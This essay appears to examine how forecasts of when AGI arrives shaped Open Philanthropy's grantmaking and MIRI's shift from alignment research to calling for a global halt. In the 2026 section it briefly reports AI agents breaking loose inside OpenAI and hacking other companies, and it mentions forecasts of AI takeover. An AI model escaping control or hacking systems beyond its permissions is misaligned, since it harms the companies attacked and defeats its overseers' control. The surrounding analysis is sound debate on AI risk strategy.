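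Karnofsky recalled spending significant time on what the foundation should do if it had ten, five or three years. He wanted to be sure it was already taking the best opportunities in each case. This is close to Yudkowsky's advice to have a policy that works without much warning, although Karnofsky reached it by imagining particular dates.

Shlegeris answered about scenarios, although Yudkowsky had asked about people. A staff member who expected AGI in 2050 could still approve a grant designed for AGI in 2030 as insurance. No one in either thread cited a grant from before ChatGPT that a person with short timelines had pushed through against the official view. Such an example would have met Yudkowsky's test most directly.

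Luke Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, which, according to Tereick's account of the forecasting programme, used to handle the foundation's forecasting grants. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he wrote that the foundation had put most of its AI money into developing talent and basic research, and less into advocating specific measures, because it was unsure how large the risk was, when the worst dangers might arrive and what could be done.

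### Yudkowsky's answers

The money spent on early scenarios did not persuade Yudkowsky. He replied that preparing for an earlier sinking excuses the well-dressed passenger only if the other passengers would have done worse without him. He thought ChatGPT, not the foundation, eventually got people to take the danger seriously, and that the foundation's influence after that was strongly harmful. He also said that when a funder tells researchers AGI is probably distant and survivable but offers to pay for papers just in case, it tends to get papers that do more harm than good. Shlegeris called this a poor model of the staff's attitudes, and said the passenger in the analogy would also have to be one of the main people preparing for an early sinking.

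Yudkowsky suspected that researchers had learned what the foundation wanted to hear. The former CHAI researcher remembered the staff trying to prevent this. Someone from the foundation had refused to tell him what they believed because they didn't want grantees to adapt to it, which he found frustrating. He acknowledged that some communities deferred heavily to the foundation, but attributed this more to its reputation for good thinking than to its money.

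Yudkowsky cited predictions by superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy on past questions, as an example of a funder getting the answers it wanted. He said they had given AI a 1 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A commenter checked the apparent source, a 2022 forecasting tournament, and found that the figure was at least 5 percent. The same forecasters expected the largest AI training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Cotra had projected $1 billion for 2025. If they had been slanting their answers towards the foundation's view, they should have predicted faster progress. Yudkowsky accepted that they might simply have been worse than the foundation at forecasting AI.

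He still thought they might have sensed which kind of disagreement the foundation would welcome, and cited its worldviews contest as evidence. In 2023 the foundation gave prizes for essays that challenged its thinking about AI. Yudkowsky complained that all the money predictably went to essays arguing for longer timelines and lower risk. An organiser confirmed that the winning essays were more sceptical of the risk than the foundation was, and said this was unsurprising in a contest for the best challenges to its views.

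That explanation is incomplete, because an essay could also have challenged the judges by arguing for earlier AGI. Before the contest, the panel's estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ran from about 10 to 45 percent, so a good argument that AGI was likely within ten years would have contradicted them all. But showing bias would require knowing how many strong essays made that argument. The contest also falls outside the period Yudkowsky had set for everyone else's evidence, and the organiser said the winners had not changed the judges' views by much. The contest is at most weak evidence about how the foundation made grants before ChatGPT.

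Concern for its reputation may have led Open Philanthropy to reduce at least one grant to MIRI. A commenter recalled from the foundation's write-up of the grant that it had considered between $500,000 and $1.5 million and chosen the lowest figure because of the signal the grant would send. The same commenter had heard that academics told the foundation's staff that MIRI were cranks. If this account is right, a shorter timeline might not have raised the amount.

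### If dates controlled the money, did they matter?

Yudkowsky's complaint seems to conflict with the lesson many readers took from his dialogue. If a forecast that AGI would arrive late led a large funder to spend badly, then timelines do change what people should do, or at least what they do.

One way to resolve the conflict is to say that a bad model can do harm even when no good one is available. Yudkowsky argues this in the thread, summing up his reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know". He thinks it is better to admit ignorance than to assert something false. On this reading, he needed the foundation to stop using a median, rather than adopt an earlier one, and to choose grants as if it had no idea whether AGI was five or fifty years away.

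His remarks about early forecasts fit this reading. He disliked the title of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, because he thought it gave up credibility for short-term attention, and he compared swapping timelines to swapping astrological signs. But he hadn't objected to the title before the thread, and when Kokotajlo said his team would probably have changed it if asked, Yudkowsky acknowledged that he might have made a mistake. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had implied early dates himself by betting at even odds in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030 and joking in 2022 about whether newly conceived children would live to see kindergarten.

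Whether the bad model did harm depends on what people would have believed without it. The former CHAI researcher argued that between 2016 and 2020 nearly everyone acted as if AGI were far away. The foundation looked at weak arguments, concluded that AGI within two decades was a real possibility, and put a lot of effort into preparing for it. If so, the realistic alternative to the foundation's forecasts was neglect, not careful planning without a date.

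Kokotajlo's experience also counts against the idea that Cotra's model only made people complacent. He changed the inputs he disagreed with in her spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, the intuition must come first and the numbers afterwards. Kokotajlo thought that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he admitted it was hard to be sure.

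On the other reading, the foundation should have expected AGI sooner and spent its money differently. A better date would then have been valuable, so the conflict remains. Yudkowsky's test supports this reading, because passing it required dissent in what he calls "the correct direction", towards shorter timelines. A grantmaker who was confident of AGI by 2030 for no good reason would have passed, while one who refused to give any date might not have.

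For this reading to hold, someone has to say which grants the earlier date would have changed. Karnofsky remembered people with the shortest timelines proposing that funders support technical alignment research more aggressively at the expense of policy, and that they give away as much money as possible. He thinks following such advice would often have made things worse, and he rejects the second proposal even if AGI is a year away. He compared a funder to a trader who needs to know whether to buy or sell a stock, and how to hedge, but not the full range of its future prices. He was defending his own record, but his critics in the thread did not describe a better portfolio of grants in any detail. In Cook's spending model, faster spending was better even with a late forecast, which suggests that a mistaken median forecast was not the only reason funders spent slowly.

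Yudkowsky's charge also combines a belief about timelines with a belief about the chance of ruin, and the two could affect grants separately. A funder that raised its estimate of the chance of ruin from 5 percent to 90 percent would have reason to change its grants, for example by paying for public warnings, even if its timeline stayed the same. MIRI disagreed with the foundation about both, so foundation staff who told MIRI to address the official view could have meant either one.

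Apart from Karnofsky's essay and Ord's eight curves, nearly all of this evidence comes from the recollections of people who were accusing the foundation, were defending it or had taken its money. It is enough to show that the chance of early AGI raised the foundation's commitment to the field, but not what the foundation would have funded instead if its median forecast for AGI had been 2035. The files on rejected applications might show that, if they record whether any were rejected because the staff thought AGI was too far away.

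## MIRI: how its strategy treats dates

MIRI has changed direction several times and has usually published its reasons, which at first did not include dates. Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of making such an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. By 2017 its staff were also thinking about how much time they had.

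### The research push of 2017

In *2017 Updates and Strategy*, published in April 2017, MIRI's senior staff reported that they now thought shorter timelines more likely. AI research was attracting more money and talent, and leading groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI had made AGI their stated goal. AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players without any large conceptual advance, which suggested that matching other human abilities might take fewer breakthroughs than staff had thought. The researchers disagreed on a timeline, but on average they thought AGI before 2035 moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. Their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability to AGI arriving later.

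This modest shift affected MIRI's plans in two ways. If AGI came early, fewer important new developers would have time to enter the field, so good relations with the existing ones mattered more. Research also had to produce results sooner, and to suit an AGI that resembled the machine learning of the day. MIRI was already making both changes and now sped them up. The inference about new developers was only partly right, since Anthropic, now one of the leading developers, was founded in 2021.

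MIRI also decided to keep its exploratory research private, partly to avoid helping anyone build AGI sooner. Staff treated the date as something they could influence as well as predict, and any delay would leave more time for alignment research.

In its December fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) attributed its new research directions to "recent changes to our overall picture of the strategic landscape" and referred readers to the April update and to Yudkowsky's essay on fire alarms. It hoped to hire about ten researchers and engineers within two years and to raise its budget from $1.9 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2019. Shorter timelines were one cause, but large donations also now allowed MIRI to run several research programmes at once, which it had wanted to do since 2015.

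Timelines also explain MIRI's hurry better than they explain its choice of research. Soares later wrote that he was most excited about work to find foundations for AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. Yet MIRI had concluded in its April update that an early AGI would probably have much in common with existing machine learning. Taken alone, that conclusion would have favoured more work on neural networks.

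### "Working under a deadline"

Three years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the push had "largely failed". He was unsure whether the team had executed the project badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was flawed. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort, partly because progress had been too slow "given our sense of how far off AGI may be" and how hard alignment seemed. Soares described the field as "working under a deadline" but gave no year.

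A rough estimate of when AGI will arrive can be enough to decide whether to continue a project. If researchers think a project needs another forty years, they will drop it whether they expect AGI in ten years or in thirty.

After losing hope in the research, MIRI looked for better plans in 2021 and 2022, supported smaller research projects and wrote up its views on the danger. It turned to governments later.

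### From research to a halt

The change came in 2023. In March Yudkowsky published an article in TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. The reaction was better than MIRI had expected, and for a week the article was the most visited page on TIME's website. In October MIRI announced that Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, had become chief executive.

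In its January 2024 mission and strategy update, MIRI ranked policy and public communication above research. Bourgon gave two main reasons. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. It had also become more hopeful that governments would act, because politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than he had expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated both reasons and added that the aim was to stop frontier AI "for a very long time".

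Only the first reason depends on when AGI will arrive, and MIRI had already acted on it in 2020 by cutting back its research. It turned towards governments after the public reaction to AI changed. Bourgon wrote that the institute "already had short timelines" before that year's releases, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still made some staff more pessimistic because they suggested that AGI might need few or no further advances in algorithms. In Yudkowsky's account, the date of AGI depends partly on how much people still have to learn, so these staff had in effect shortened their timelines, though Bourgon did not say by how many years.

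In a footnote, Bourgon reported that MIRI had polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023. Their median forecast was 9 years until AGI and the mean was 14.6, with one researcher predicting 52. Bourgon wrote that AGI might be only a few years away and no longer seemed likely to take thirty years or more.

Lisa Thiergart, a colleague who agreed about the danger, dissented in another footnote. She accepted a short-term push on policy but thought MIRI's advantage in the medium to long term lay in research, especially technical work that could support regulation. She doubted that governments would pass substantial regulation within one to three years, and expected more from persuading AI companies and building a scientific consensus.

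In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development "before it is too late". Until they agreed, it asked governments and companies to build an "off-switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop later. In a funding update at the end of that year, MIRI concluded that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It named no year in either document.

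### Would fifty years change the plan?

Research is too slow if it needs more time than is left before AGI. In his TIME article, Yudkowsky wrote that AI had taken more than sixty years to get from the original idea to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman intelligence safe could take at least half as long. If it does take thirty years, somebody who expects AGI in nine years and somebody who expects it in twenty-five should both conclude that research alone will fail, but the MIRI researcher who predicted 52 years should not. MIRI can therefore ignore most arguments about whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2040, but it does need to know that AGI is unlikely to arrive as late as 2075.

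This indifference to the exact year rests on MIRI's pessimism about research, so the dispute over whether dates matter is largely about how hard alignment is. A commenter on the January update thought that people might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. The commenter estimated that only ten or twenty people had tried original approaches, and argued that science sometimes advances suddenly, as physics did with Einstein. If ten years of work could be enough, it matters a great deal whether AGI is five years away or fifteen, and a good forecast is valuable.

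MIRI comes closest to addressing a distant AGI in the same comments. Someone replying for the institute was comfortable assuming that nobody would solve alignment in time, but without that assumption would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". This was one person's view, but it fits the reasons Bourgon gave, and it means that a sufficiently late date would weaken the case for a halt.

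MIRI would not necessarily go back to its old research. Bourgon says that Soares and Yudkowsky both think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They would rather people first made themselves smarter, for example by uploading (running a copy of a human mind on a computer), and left alignment to those smarter people. Fifty years might be enough for that.

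The halt is supposed to provide the same kind of time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose stopping dangerous AI development, with no set end date, until it can proceed without risks such as extinction. A reader of MIRI's update on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that people might put all their extra effort into a pause because uploading is out of reach on current AGI timelines. If AGI were fifty years away, people would already have much of the time that a halt is meant to provide. An off-switch would still be useful, but there would be little reason to ban today's training runs, since none of them could produce AGI.

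The plan also depends on AGI not arriving too soon. MIRI listed a short book for general readers among its possible projects in May 2024, and the book came out sixteen months later. A treaty would probably take longer. If AGI were certain to arrive within a year, most of this work would come too late. Bourgon conceded that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" but thought every other plan he knew of was worse. If he was right, an early date would lower MIRI's chance of success without giving it a better option. The halt would then be MIRI's best choice for any arrival date from the very near future to about thirty years away, but not for every possible date.

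### The book and after

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, centrally claims that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", with anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. Because the claim is conditional, a reader can accept it and still believe that superintelligence is a century away. The reader would need a view about timing only to decide whether to act on the claim now.

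In its first fundraising appeal in six years, MIRI (2025) told donors that "the next few years may be an especially important window of opportunity". It planned to hire more staff and spend about $8 million in 2026. It also wanted to hold two years of expenses in reserve so that it could start projects with long time horizons. An organisation that was sure it had only two years would have little reason to save so much. The appeal raised $3.4 million. MIRI reported in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) that it then received $10 million from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, which it said put it in a very strong position for the next few years.

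MIRI's public statements in 2026 have dealt more with events than with forecasts. In June, when it announced its news and analysis channel, AI StopWatch, MIRI described its work since 2024 as informing policymakers and the public about the risks and "the need for a global halt". In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, published in September, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recounted how AI agents had broken loose inside OpenAI and begun hacking other companies by July. In a later update, *Meeting the moment*, MIRI cited these incidents, the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, and calls from AI executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown.

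Forecasts were shortening over the same months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) described many people revising their timelines in November, including Christiano, who thought AI might take over within six to twelve months. MIRI was already asking for a halt, so these revisions gave it no reason to ask for something else, though they might affect how it pursues one. In 2025 it had told donors that it would write less new material and spend more time responding to the news and helping others raise the alarm. That makes sense if time is short, but also when the public has started to pay attention, and MIRI did not say that it made the decision because of a date.

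Soares, now MIRI's president, said on a podcast that it looked more than 50 percent likely "that we don't have a decade", as Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. He has not paid into his retirement account for about ten years, so he stopped at roughly the time when MIRI's researchers still thought there was a good chance that AGI would take until after 2035. His decision was compatible with that view, because a person who expects AI to kill everyone within a few decades does not expect to need retirement savings, whichever decade it happens in.

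### Yudkowsky's own dates

Yudkowsky has given dates more freely than his objections to them suggest. In 1999, before he co-founded the institute, he gave 2020 as his forecast. On dates alone, he did worse than Moravec, whose forecast of human equivalence by about 2028 could still prove roughly right.

In 2017 Yudkowsky made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky will owe $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030. The deal could suit a borrower who thought the risk was quite small, because money also doubles in thirteen years if it earns about 5.5 percent a year above inflation. So the bet shows that Yudkowsky took the possibility of an early catastrophe seriously, but not that he gave it even odds, as the stakes might suggest.

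His December 2022 joke about kindergarten also implies a date. American children usually start kindergarten at five, so those conceived that month would start in 2028 or 2029. The joke suggests a short timeline, but he didn't attach a probability to it, so nobody could fairly call it wrong if those children start school as usual.

Yudkowsky objects to naming years partly because he feared that stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. He also wrote in the 2021 dialogue that timelines had not been good for his own mental health and that other people might cope less well. This second worry is reasonable, but it applies about as much to any warning of early doom, such as telling people that they may not live to see their children start school.

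Yudkowsky's comparison of timelines to astrological signs suggests that people exchange timelines to show what kind of person they are, and that the content is worthless. That is too strong for MIRI, which had just used its sense of "how far off AGI may be" in deciding to abandon its main research project in 2020.

### The title of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo was willing to change the title of *AI 2027*, but that didn't settle whether the year in it would damage credibility, as Yudkowsky feared. Valentine (2025) gave that worry some support in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposing that if 2028 arrives and feels much like 2025, people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom. Valentine mentioned both *AI 2027* and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares as sources of the current momentum. If 2027 passes quietly, many readers will treat the title as a failed prediction, even if Kokotajlo and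 his coauthors always gave later dates a good chance.

Valentine's main complaint, though, was that AGI always seems to be "just around the corner". They compared the warnings to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever without getting any higher. Leaving out the year doesn't answer that complaint and may strengthen it, because a warning without a date can be repeated every year. *AI 2027* at least gave readers a date when they could check its forecast.

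Some critics also expected the year in the title to look foolish by now, but it has held up better than Yudkowsky might have feared. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project predicted in November 2026 that an AI able to match the researchers at a leading lab would arrive sometime in 2027 if development continued on its current path. That is still a forecast, and such an AI is only one step in the scenario.

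### Being scored

One commenter on MIRI's communications strategy objected that its researchers rarely predict anything that others could test before the catastrophe. Yudkowsky usually responds to this objection that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps on the way. Another commenter supported him by pointing out that scientists can forecast the climate in 2100 without knowing next month's weather. A third replied that any such forecast also implies something about 2040 and 2070, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky before impact.

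Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, defended Yudkowsky with a chess analogy. Anyone can be confident that Stockfish, a very strong chess program, will win a game, even though their guesses about the middle of the game are likely to be wrong. On this view, Yudkowsky's past doubts about neural networks hardly matter, because he never relied on a particular route to AGI.

The chess analogy works for the claim that superintelligence would defeat humanity. It doesn't help with timing, because someone can know who will win a chess game without knowing how many moves are left. MIRI needed a view of how much time was left when it gave up its research push and when it chose to seek a halt. Critics can fairly ask to see that view, even if they accept everything Yudkowsky believes about the outcome.

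Yudkowsky is right that "I don't know" is better than a bad number when the number would mislead people and they could act well without it. But he has conceded that his behaviour implies a median well before 2050, and he could not say that alignment research will take too long if he had no idea when AGI will arrive. A wide range of dates would express his uncertainty and still let others check the part of the range that his plans rely on. MIRI did this when it reported its 2023 poll in a footnote, with a median, a mean, an outlier and a warning about how uncertain the figures were. If AGI hasn't arrived by late 2032, more than half of the researchers polled will have guessed too early.
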